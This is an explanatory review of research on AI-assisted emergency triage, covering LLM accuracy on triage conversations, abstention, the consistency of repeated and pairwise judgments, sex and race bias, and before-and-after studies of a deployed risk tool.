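*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,057 real triage conversations at three Korean university hospitals. All the patients were at levels 3 to 5 of the Korean scale, so the study gives no information about emergencies. Sicker people were left out because asking them for consent could have delayed their treatment. The models read the Korean transcripts, which included vital signs only if someone had said them aloud. Lee and colleagues scored each model on how well it separated level 3, which they called urgent, from levels 4 and 5.

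Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model, at 73.8%. Calling every patient urgent would have been almost as accurate, because 72.0% of them were. The model was still more useful than that rule, because it correctly classified 68% of the urgent patients and 89% of the others.

Lee and colleagues then added three worked examples to the prompt, with instructions to infer severity when facts were missing and to avoid undertriage when still unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recognised 89% of the urgent patients but only 33% of the others, and its accuracy stayed almost the same. The instructions had made it more cautious but no better at telling the two groups apart, and the average of its two recognition rates fell from 78% to 61%. The examples did help some weaker models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose from 26.9% to 61.5%.

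The three best models all gave the same wrong answer in 62 cases, overtriaging 26 patients and undertriaging 36. Half of the overtriaged patients had minor injuries and had mentioned pain or bleeding, and the models called even slight head injuries urgent. Twelve of the undertriaged patients had been referred from an outpatient clinic or another hospital. The nurse knew this, but nobody mentioned it in the conversation. Others had played down their own symptoms, as friends and family did in the ChatGPT Health test. In four of the 62 cases, physicians judged that the nurse had made the mistake.

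### Dialogues written from the answer

Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, found that a model triaged much more accurately when it was given a conversation as well as basic record data. They took 1,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, 200 at each ESI level, and reset them among pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca. GPT-4.1 wrote a short Arabic dialogue for each case. GPT-5.2 chose the correct level in 41.8% of cases when given only the record's basic fields, such as the complaint, vital signs and pain score, and in 71.1% when also given the dialogue. Undertriage fell from 31.6% to 6.4%, and the number of level-1 patients it recognised rose from 19 of 200 to 186.

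This is weak evidence that conversations help, because GPT-4.1 knew the correct level when it wrote each dialogue. Its instructions also described how patients at each level behave. A level-1 patient might be unconscious, with a bystander answering the nurse, while a level-5 patient mainly wants reassurance. Albalawi and colleagues compared 50 dialogues with the records and found no new clinical facts in them. About 36% of the items came straight from the record, and the other 64% rephrased it or put it in context. If the dialogues added no facts, the gain of 29 percentage points probably came from clues to the level that GPT-4.1 had written into them. Albalawi and colleagues list the use of the true levels as a limitation but attribute the improvement to the narrative context.

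### Is the weakness in the models or in the tests?

The two studies with generated dialogues reached opposite results from the same hospital's records, so the way researchers generate a conversation clearly matters. Srirag and colleagues' data also suggest that generated conversations made their models look worse. They repeated the test on conversations that two experienced emergency clinicians had written. By the end of these conversations, the six models had kappas of 0.48 to 0.63, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 on the generated ones. Three models came within 0.04 of their scores on complete records. The clinicians' conversations covered different cases, and there were at most 50, so each score is very uncertain. Still, much of the drop in the main experiment may come from the generated text.

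The tests themselves can't explain the whole gap, however. The clinicians read the same generated conversations as the models and usually chose the right level, so the conversations contained the necessary information. The models also failed to improve with more turns on the handwritten conversations. The Korean conversations were real, yet the best model's overall accuracy was hardly better than that of a rule that used no information about the patient. The models therefore seem to have a real weakness in combining facts from a conversation, but the size of the gap between 0.295 and 0.9 probably depends a good deal on the test.

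### What never reaches the text

A model that interpreted triage conversations perfectly would still miss pallor, sweating, distress or laboured breathing, which a nurse sees and has little reason to mention aloud. Albalawi and colleagues note that their test left out gait, facial signs of pain and general appearance, among other things. When GPT-5.2 had only the basic fields, it recognised fewer than one in ten level-1 patients. Nurses may have recognised by sight some of the patients it missed. The model itself also accounts for part of the failure, since a simple statistical method using the same fields had higher overall accuracy (54.5% against 41.8%).

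Audio could recover some of these signs. Lee and colleagues cite a character error rate of about 5% for the speech-recognition system Whisper on emergency conversations, which is low enough for a usable transcript. But a transcript doesn't show that a patient had to stop for breath between words. According to Zhu and colleagues, TriageSim, an earlier project by some of Srirag's team, tested triage from text, speech-recognition transcripts and audio directly. Its conversations were generated, so patients would sound breathless only if the software made them sound that way.

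Tests with images or sensors are further behind. Zhu and colleagues also list 3MDBench, a benchmark that goes beyond text but simulates telemedicine consultations and scores diagnosis. Albalawi and colleagues propose a system combining microphones at the triage desk with readings from medical devices, but they tested only text. None of these studies gave a model a picture or video of a real patient arriving at an emergency department.

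### Letting the model abstain

A model that lacks information could abstain, leaving the decision to someone else. *I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) describes a model of this kind, developed on 560,486 adult emergency visits. It uses conformal prediction at triage to predict where patients will go after the emergency department.

The method could also be used to decide whether a case is an emergency. Researchers first take past patients whose correct answer they know, and look at the probability the model gave to that answer. Suppose it was at least 30% for 95 out of every 100 patients. For a new patient, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model puts "emergency" at 85% and "not an emergency" at 15%, only "emergency" is left, and the system gives that answer. If it puts them at 60% and 40%, both are left and the system abstains. As long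 as new patients resemble the past ones, the correct answer will be among those kept about 95% of the time.

In conformal prediction, the 5% error margin applies to all patients together, including those for whom the system kept both answers. The system can't be wrong about those patients, so all the errors fall on the ones given a single answer. If 500 of 1,000 patients get a single answer and the system makes 50 errors, it is wrong about one in ten of those 500. The errors could also be concentrated among the sickest patients. With the northern Californian mix, 181 of the 1,000 patients would be at level 1 or 2, and 50 missed emergencies would be 28% of them. A separate, stricter margin for emergencies would limit this, but the system would then abstain more often.

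Abstention has worked well on an easier task. *Osler* (2026) describes a family of open medical models, one of which reached 98.2% accuracy on clinical documents when it passed the least certain 20% to people. But on a new and easier set of questions, the models' average confidence was about 80%, while their accuracy was nearly 90%. A system whose confidence threshold was chosen on one kind of case may hand over far too many cases of another kind, or too few.

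A model also can't be uncertain about something it has no hint of. If a man looks grey but his transcript reads like indigestion, the model may confidently send him to the waiting room. In ELICITED, most models with enough severe errors to compare were at least as confident when they put a level-1 or level-2 patient at level 4 or 5 as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in those errors, which suggests abstention may work better with stronger models.

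When a model's estimate is uncertain, a triage system could put another question to the patient instead of handing them over. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, typically responded in 0.4 seconds. That is fast enough to reassess a patient after every reply, but a person or a program still has to choose the next question.

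### Who handles the rest

In an emergency department, the triage nurse would assess the patients the model could not classify. These would mostly be the harder cases, so a model that classified half the patients would save less than half of the nurse's time. The nurse would also need to look at the classified patients, because the model could not see them.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients into critical, urgent and routine. It places cases it could not classify, or classified with too little confidence, directly after the critical ones and ahead of the urgent ones, because putting them last would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The system also never sends a reassuring message. Even patients it labels routine get instructions on when to seek more urgent help, since the label only suggests an order for the queue.

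People who consult a chatbot at home have no nurse nearby. If a service reached a triage decision for 500 of 1,000 users, a nurse would have to speak to the other 500. At the two to five minutes per person that the Australasian policy allows for triage, this would take 17 to 42 hours. A service without nurses could tell all 500 to go to an emergency department, but many would not need to.

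## Does the same patient get the same level every time?

An LLM can give a patient two different levels when it reads the same record twice. Its judgments can also contradict each other when it compares patients in pairs, and its answer can change when someone alters a detail that has no bearing on urgency. A model can be free of one of these faults and still have the others.

### The same record, read twice

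An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, while at higher settings it draws at random and sometimes picks a less probable one. If the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and the model gives level 2 a probability of 70% and level 3 a probability of 30%, it will answer "2" in about seven runs out of ten. Models that write out their reasoning first can vary more between runs, because one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences between computers can change the answer when two levels are almost equally probable.

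Suppose two men with identical symptoms and vital signs arrive ten minutes apart, and for each of them the model assigns one level 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The chance that they get different levels is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. In that case, one would get a bed and the other would sit in the waiting room, with no medical reason for the difference. Staff probably wouldn't notice, because they triage each patient once and don't see what another run would have given.

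How often a model changes its answer for the same patient varies a great deal between studies. In Benning and colleagues' German test, the output varied substantially in 23% of the cases they reran, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 gave almost the same answers both times in Kütahya. Repeatability depends on the cases as well as the model. Cai and colleagues used 50 urology cases, half of which needed immediate emergency evaluation. The models generally recognised those, but often confused routine outpatient care with staying at home. Models tend to repeat their answers on obvious emergencies, so a repeatability test needs plenty of borderline patients.

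Hospitals could run each case five times and take the most common answer. With the 70–30 split, that would produce level 2 about 84% of the time, and the two men would get different levels in 27% of cases instead of 42%. But if level 3 was correct, the vote would also make the model wrong more often. Setting the temperature to zero has the same drawback, since it can turn a 51% preference into the same answer every time. Disagreement between runs is also useful, because a case that splits three to two is probably close, and the system could pass it to a nurse.

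### Three patients who cannot be put in order

Triage levels leave many patients tied. More than half of the Boston patients in *Can LLMs Rank?* were at level 3, so someone still has to decide which of them goes first. Asking an LLM to rank everyone in the waiting room at once is unreliable, because the order and length of the list affect its ranking. The usual alternative is to ask about two patients at a time, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-4, and combine the answers into one list.

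A model's pairwise comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. It might put patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Each choice may look defensible on its own, but no order of the three satisfies all of them. Statisticians call this a circular triad. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so random choices would produce a circular triad in a quarter of all trios on average.

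The researchers drew 500 patients from the MIMIC-IV database, keeping the hospital's mix of ESI levels, and tested three small open models that they could run on their own computer. The prompt defined the five ESI levels and asked which of two patients a doctor should see first. Each model judged a random 40% of the 124,750 possible pairs, then did the same with a new random selection. Sometimes a model's answer and explanation favored different patients, and the researchers used another model to decide which patient to count as the answer.

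They measured coherence within a run with a coefficient from 1940, ζ (zeta):

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

ζ is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cycles and T_max is the largest number possible, so a ζ of 1 means there are no cycles. With 500 patients there are 20.7 million trios, of which at most about 5.2 million can be cycles, so the share of trios that form a cycle is (1 − ζ) × 25.15%. The study compared the lists from two runs using Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

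| Model | ζ | Trios that form a cycle | τ between two runs | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 | 5.1% |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least within a run. The paper ranks the models on τ, with Qwen first and Llama last, but their scores on the triage data differ by only 0.002, too little to choose between them.

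Ten waiting patients make 120 possible trios, so at these rates a model would produce three to five cycles among them. The number could be higher, because the sickest patients will already have beds and those still waiting will be more alike. The paper cites earlier research that found more contradictions when the items were close in quality.

When comparisons form a cycle, a patient's place depends on how the software builds the list. Suppose A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. If B and C are already waiting in that order when A arrives, A goes first if the software starts comparing from the front of the queue and last if it starts from the back. Counting wins doesn't settle the order either, because each patient has one. In a larger waiting room, comparisons with other patients will usually break the tie. In the paper's simulations, three methods of combining the comparisons gave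 nearly identical results, so the quality of the comparisons mattered more than the method.

A program that produces few cycles can still produce an unstable list. If it shuffled the patients at random on each run and answered every comparison according to that shuffle, it would produce no cycles, but its list would change from run to run. A program could also give the same contradictory answers on every run and always produce the same list. More comparisons make the list steadier from run to run, but they don't remove the contradictions.

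The share of cycles stayed about the same as the number of patients grew. In a standard theoretical model, where errors happen mainly between patients of similar urgency, the share would fall quickly. The researchers conclude that LLM errors do not follow that pattern, but their method can't show this. They sampled the smaller groups at random from the full set, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of cycles as the whole, whatever causes the errors. This does mean a hospital can estimate a model's cycle rate from 30 patients, which takes 435 comparisons.

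Neither measure tests whether the order is right. A model that always ranked women behind men but was otherwise coherent could score perfectly on both.

### Changing the patient's sex or race

Researchers test for that kind of bias by copying a record, changing one detail and comparing the two levels. They also need to know how often the level changes when the record stays the same. If a model changes its answer in 23% of reruns, a change in 23% of cases after swapping the patient's sex is no evidence that sex matters, unless the changes tend to go in one direction.

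Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied sex and race together in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, which first appeared as the preprint *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025). They wrote 12 versions of each patient in a public sample of MIMIC-IV, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Seven models assigned ESI levels to the 2,280 versions at a temperature of zero.

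Five of the seven models showed statistically significant differences by race, and three of those five also differed by sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. For identical symptoms, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a level. Giving it detailed guidelines to reason through reduced that gap to 0.23. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest gap between any two groups was 0.06. Claude 3 Sonnet rated women more urgent than men, with average levels of 2.68 and 2.95.

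The paper reports that White men were the least favoured group in all seven models, but its own table shows this for only three, including one tie, so the models did not all have the same bias.

SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang in which teams of open models triaged pairs of records that differed only in a word for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version more urgent than the one with no race stated, and in the other three they rated both the same.

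The same Lee study looked at missing information, which is probably the most common difference between two records of similar patients. On 1,000 Boston visits, chosen to include incomplete records, GPT-4o had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.56 with the nurses, or 0.65 when its prompt included 40 similar past cases. Two conventional statistical models that used only the structured fields scored 0.35 and 0.41. Lee, Shang and colleagues conclude that LLMs handle gaps in the data better. However, a method built on BioBERT, a much smaller and older language model, matched the nurses as often as GPT-4o did with past cases (68%). The scores pool complete and incomplete records, so they don't show how much a missing pulse or blood pressure reduces agreement with the nurses.

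The case for LLMs is stronger when the test patients come from a different hospital. Given past cases from one Korean hospital, GPT-4o matched the expert levels for 71.8% of 580 patients at another. It matched 52.0% without those cases, and the BioBERT method matched 48.4%.

### A model trained to copy the nurses

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on nurses' triage decisions mainly to study the nurses. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital until its kappa with the recorded levels was 0.72, about as close as two people usually get. Another model rewrote 72,444 test records with the patient's sex swapped, and the fine-tuned model triaged both versions of every record. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on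 MIMIC-IV. Two reviewers checked 500 of the Bordeaux rewrites and 250 of those from MIMIC-IV, and found no changes to the medical facts beyond minor slips.

| Out of 10,000 pairs | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Level changed when the sex changed | 840 | 2,816 |
| Female version less urgent | about 475 | about 1,517 |
| Male version less urgent | about 365 | about 1,299 |
| Net difference | 109 | 218 |

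The net effect against women is therefore about 1.1% in Bordeaux and 2.2% in Boston. The average shift was 0.01 to 0.02 of a level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues say is unlikely to matter clinically for any one patient. But in Boston, swapping a patient's sex changed the predicted level for more than a quarter of patients, and most of those changes cancelled out.

Some of the changes in predicted urgency probably have nothing to do with the patient's sex. When the researchers swapped only the wording of the notes, the predictions became more urgent on balance, whether the swap was from man to woman or from woman to man. When they swapped only the entry in the sex field, the predictions became less urgent, again for both swaps. A preference for one sex can't explain shifts that are the same for both swaps, and they may come from the editing itself.

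### One headache in 630 trials

The largest effect came from a single set of symptoms. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances, and changed only the age and sex. Three models answered each version 30 times. These are the shares of answers that sent a young patient to the emergency department:

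| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At age 65, the difference disappeared. The models rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension. This is raised pressure around the brain with no visible cause, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, the models still considered a tumour or other mass possible.

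Sex is relevant to the diagnosis here, so the models were right to take some account of it. But a likely explanation for a young woman's headache does not rule out a tumour or a clot, and the condition the models preferred can itself cause permanent loss of sight. Repeating one case 30 times shows how consistently the models produce this gap for that patient, but not how many other complaints lead to the same gap.

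### Labels and hints

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) studied details such as insurance, housing, missed appointments and how the patient travelled to hospital, which can stand in for race and sex. For each of 32 such variables, Zhang wrote one favourable and one unfavourable sentence, and added either one or neither to 220 MIMIC-IV records. GPT-4o mini then assigned an ESI level.

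For about three-quarters of the variables, the favourable and unfavourable sentences produced significantly different average levels. Some variables moved the level in the same direction whichever sentence Zhang used, so mentioning the subject was enough to change the rating. The model rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance, and in the hospital's records White patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients of the same acuity. A model that never used race could therefore still favour White patients.

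Some of the 32 details are relevant, though. One is a hospital discharge within the past two weeks, and another is the patient's fear of a violent partner. A good nurse would take both seriously. Zhang also didn't add a neutral sentence, such as one about the colour of the patient's coat, to test whether any extra text would shift the level.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoid much of this problem by using what later happened to the patients. Their paper, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team paired patients from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess who had similar severity on arrival, but only one of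 whom later deteriorated. Asked which patient to prioritise, three open models picked the one who later deteriorated much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons that tested 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. This label made a model switch to the patient who stayed stable in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect, so extra text alone does not explain the result.

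Stigmatising phrases also did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the paired phrases were not exact equivalents. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second describes a patient at greater immediate risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so a lower priority would be hard to defend. The phrase "17 visits in the past 12 months" is more ambiguous, because it leaves out the chronic illnesses that its neutral counterpart mentions.

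The study doesn't show whether frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than others with the same vital signs. If they were, there would be some justification for a model to lower their priority, though doing so would sometimes be wrong. Results also varied a lot between models, and Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it.

### Why some tests find nothing

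*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by contrast, reported no significant effect of race or sex. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 written cases, and according to Lee, Shang and colleagues, this did not change the model's performance.

One reason is sample size. A test would need about 5,400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one in Bordeaux, where 8.4% of pairs changed and the net difference was 1.1%. The ChatGPT Health test had 480 male–female pairs, and the GPT-4 test had 45 cases. Both could have detected an effect as large as Wong's if they had included the right patient, but neither could have ruled out a small one.

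The cases and the scoring also affect whether a test detects a label's influence. A textbook heart attack is so clearly urgent that a label is unlikely to change the answer, but records from an ordinary department include many patients near the boundary between two levels. The GPT-4 test used only three categories of urgency, so a shift that would have moved a patient from ESI level 3 to level 2 could have left the answer unchanged. It also marked answers as right or wrong, so the score would stay the same if a label corrected three answers and made three others wrong.

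Averaging can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent effect of race across their models, so the effect may still differ from one model to another, as it did in the Lee study. Developers may also have trained models to ignore race when a record states it outright, while they paid less attention to phrases such as "frequent visitor". That would fit both Jarrett's results and Zhang's, but neither study tested it.

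### The same disparities in human triage

Some of these patterns also appear in nurses' triage. Sax and colleagues' audit in California found more undertriage of Black patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite studies in which women with a heart attack or unstable angina received less urgent levels than men. They also cite longer waits and more undertriage for women with strokes or abdominal pain. Jarrett's team compares its results with the way staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers".

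A model could have learned these patterns from medical records or from writing about patients. That explanation is strongest for the Bordeaux model, because its developers trained it to reproduce nurses' levels. It fits the general models' treatment of race poorly. If they had learned the disparity in the Californian records, they would have rated Black patients less urgent, but Wang's teams rated them more urgent. Lee, Shang and colleagues suspect a side effect of safety training, though they did not test this.

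Guerra-Adames and colleagues think a model that copies nurses' prejudices could be useful as a "bias mirror". A nurse never sees the same patient twice with only the sex changed, but a model trained on that nurse's decisions can triage both versions. A hospital could use the model to find the complaints for which its recorded triage levels depend on sex, and have clinicians review those cases.

The method can also wrongly suggest prejudice, because the model has only what the nurse recorded. Suppose women with chest pain at one hospital looked less ill, on average, than the men, but the nurses did not write this down. The model would learn to give women a less urgent level. Swapping the sex in a record would then change the level, and a sound judgement would look like prejudice.

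Removing sex from the records is not a safe remedy either. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on sex-neutral records, the gap disappeared, as expected, since the two versions of a patient became almost the same text. But a nurse assessing belly pain needs to know whether the patient could be pregnant, and a model without that information could miss an ectopic pregnancy.

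## Does AI support make triage safer in working emergency departments?

The best evidence suggests that one type of AI model makes triage safer, but nobody has yet shown that patients end up healthier. In the largest study, nurses recognised more of the critically ill patients after their hospitals introduced an AI tool that was not an LLM, and patients moved through the departments faster. No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether patients do better when an LLM suggests their triage level.

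### Learning from what happened to past patients

The Bordeaux model learned from nurses' triage levels, including any errors in them. KATE, a commercial triage tool used at some US hospitals, has the same limitation because its developers trained it on ESI levels. Developers can instead train a model on whether patients died, went to intensive care, had emergency surgery or stayed in hospital after triage, although these outcomes are also an imperfect standard.

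Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), describe a tool of this kind from Johns Hopkins University. It estimates the chance of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission. Its inputs are age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs, all of which staff already collect on arrival.

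The tool uses a random forest, according to Jikguard's news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). This was also the most common algorithm in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past patients into small groups of similar people using yes-or-no questions, such as whether their oxygen saturation was below 93% and whether they were over 65. If 4 of the 50 patients in a group needed critical care, the tree's estimate for a new patient who falls into that group is 8%. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of visits, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their estimates cancels out some of those mistakes.

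A nurse needs a triage level, so the developers set cut-offs that convert the tool's percentages into one. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts about the patient led to it, and the nurse can choose a different level.

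Data cannot determine the cut-offs, which depend on the cost ratio in the threshold rule. ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) presents it as an advantage that each department can adapt such algorithms to its own patients, resources and "operational objectives". In practice, this means the hospital and its supplier choose the cut-offs. Crowding could then influence triage levels again, because a hospital short of beds could raise the cut-off for level 2, and the nurses might not know.

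Triage levels also change meaning when a model suggests them. The hypothetical woman with belly pain is level 3 on the ESI, but a model might estimate her chance of admission at 10% and suggest level 4. Each level would be correct under the rules used to assign it.

Some ESI level 2 patients, such as a health worker with a needle-stick injury or many people with kidney stones, have a low risk of all three outcomes. The tool does not use pain scores, and the nurse has to recognise these patients without its help.

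### Three departments before and after

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a test of the tool at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system. The study compared the 180 days before each department began using the tool with the 180 days after. The figures below come from the follow-up by Levin and colleagues, except the counts for levels 1 and 2, which were calculated by subtracting the other counts from the total.

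| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay, leaving out patients who left early | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses gave levels 1 and 2 to a smaller share of patients, yet according to Jikguard they identified more of those who went on to need critical care. This is the study's strongest result, because nurses who had only become more reluctant to give urgent levels would have missed more critically ill patients. It suggests that nurses became better at judging which patients were urgent, unless the critically ill patients in the second period were easier to recognise.

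Most of the change was at the less urgent end of the scale. The departments placed about 12,400 more patients at levels 4 and 5, where many could go to the fast track. More older patients received urgent levels, and more young patients received less urgent ones. Shortness of breath became more common among the urgent patients, and chest pain became more common among the less urgent.

The safety of moving so many people to lower-acuity levels depends on how many of them had something serious. A low level for a healthy 25-year-old with chest pain may well be right. But Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after emergency care, so they could not have counted those who went home with an undetected emergency. If this happened to one in 1,000 of the additional level-4 and level-5 patients, that would be about 12 people.

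Patients' median stay in the departments also fell, by 19 minutes, of which Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Critically ill patients benefited most, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner. That wait usually depends on whether an intensive care bed is free, which no triage tool controls.

### What else changed between the two periods

A before-and-after study cannot separate a tool's effects from those of other changes that happened at the same time, unless the researchers adjust for them. The rollout ran from 19 May 2021 to 4 April 2023. For a department that started on the first date, the "before" period ran from November 2020 to May 2021, which included a pandemic winter, and the "after" period covered the summer and autumn. For one that started on the last date, "before" ran from October to April and "after" from April to the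 end of September. Both comparisons would have been between a winter and a summer. Taylor and colleagues list seasonal trends as a possible source of error.

The increase in visits is also hard to explain by the tool alone. Levin and colleagues credit the shorter stays with making room for 9.6% more visits, but in their model of a full department, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more. The tool may have freed more space than that, because the longest stays shortened by more than the median did. Patients returning after avoiding hospitals during the pandemic probably also contributed to the increase.

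The nurses' choices also do not show clearly how much the tool helped. Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each suggestion and then gave their own triage level. Those who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than the tool on every measure. Following good advice could explain this pattern, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed most may instead have had better judgement, which would also make them better at recognising when the tool was wrong.

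Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the result. Johns Hopkins has licensed the tool to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. Levin and Hinson, who also worked on the original study, are entitled to royalties and work for another Danaher subsidiary. Danaher also paid for the follow-up, which found $15.4 million in additional revenue over the 180 days. The profit was $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. The gain comes from seeing more patients, so a hospital could have a good reason to buy the tool even if it made no difference to safety.

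### What an AUC leaves open

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and remote triage. Four of the studies tested how well AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, with a pooled AUC of 0.874.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. At 0.874, the model would rank about seven in eight such pairs correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

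The studies differed a great deal, and Ashour and colleagues expect the AUC in a new setting to be between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that compared AI with another method on the same patients, the AI's AUC was substantially higher, by 0.065 to 0.120.

But an AUC covers every cut-off at once, and a department has to use one. Suppose a model with an AUC of 0.874 scores 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are critically ill, and the scores of the sick and the well both follow bell curves of the same width. Three possible cut-offs give these results:

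| Cut-off | Critically ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | about 650 |
| Medium | 54 | about 1,550 |
| Low | 26 | about 3,000 |

All three rows describe the same model. If missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the high cut-off does the least harm of the three. At 50 times, the medium cut-off does the least harm, and at 100 times, the low one does.

The AUC also does not measure calibration, meaning whether the risk estimates are accurate. Doubling every estimate would not change the order of the patients, so the AUC would stay the same. But a department that flagged everyone above 2% would then also flag patients whose original estimates were between 1% and 2%. Estimates can be too high when a hospital adopts a model trained on sicker patients elsewhere. Ashour and colleagues list poor reporting of calibration and too little testing at other hospitals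 among the main weaknesses of the research.

Ashour and colleagues also estimated that, over 10,000 emergency visits, AI support might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critically ill patients and 45 to 120 more false alarms. For a department with 50,000 visits a year, that means 60 to 190 fewer misses and 225 to 600 more false alarms. At worst, there would be ten more false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found, which most people would accept. But these figures come from a model with assumed illness rates and cut-offs, and no hospital has observed them. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not establish better outcomes for patients or readiness for routine use.

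### Trials of AI triage

Randomly assigning patients to triage with or without AI would avoid the problem of changing seasons. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, lists a review by Yi and colleagues that found seven prospective studies of AI triage, five of them randomised. The studies date from 2017 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about current LLMs.

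A more recent trial, *Evaluation of AI tools for triage and risk stratification in emergency medicine*, randomly assigned 300 patients over 14 days, half of them to AI-assisted triage. With the northern Californian mix of patients, a group of 150 would include about one person at level 1. A trial of that size can measure waiting times but is too small to show whether triage became safer for the sickest patients.

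*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports shorter waits and fewer deaths with AI-supported triage. Nurses at a state hospital in Istanbul triaged 18,000 adults over 23 days, 6,000 with each of three systems: the ESI, the Manchester scale and Infermedica, a commercial system that asks adaptive questions about symptoms and calculates a risk score. Patients triaged with Infermedica waited an average of 15 minutes for a physician, compared with 25 with the ESI and 35 with the Manchester scale. Their odds of dying in the department were 39% lower than with the ESI and 61% lower than with the Manchester scale.

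There are good reasons not to believe these differences:

- Boğa calls the patients randomised in the abstract but repeatedly describes the study as observational in the text, and warns against causal conclusions.
- The paper sorts patients into good, moderate and poor risk by vital signs and symptoms on arrival, using the same definitions for all three systems. Twice as many Manchester patients as Infermedica patients were in the poor group (20.0% against 9.9%). Random allocation of 18,000 people would almost never produce such a gap, so either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with or the triage system affected the grouping.
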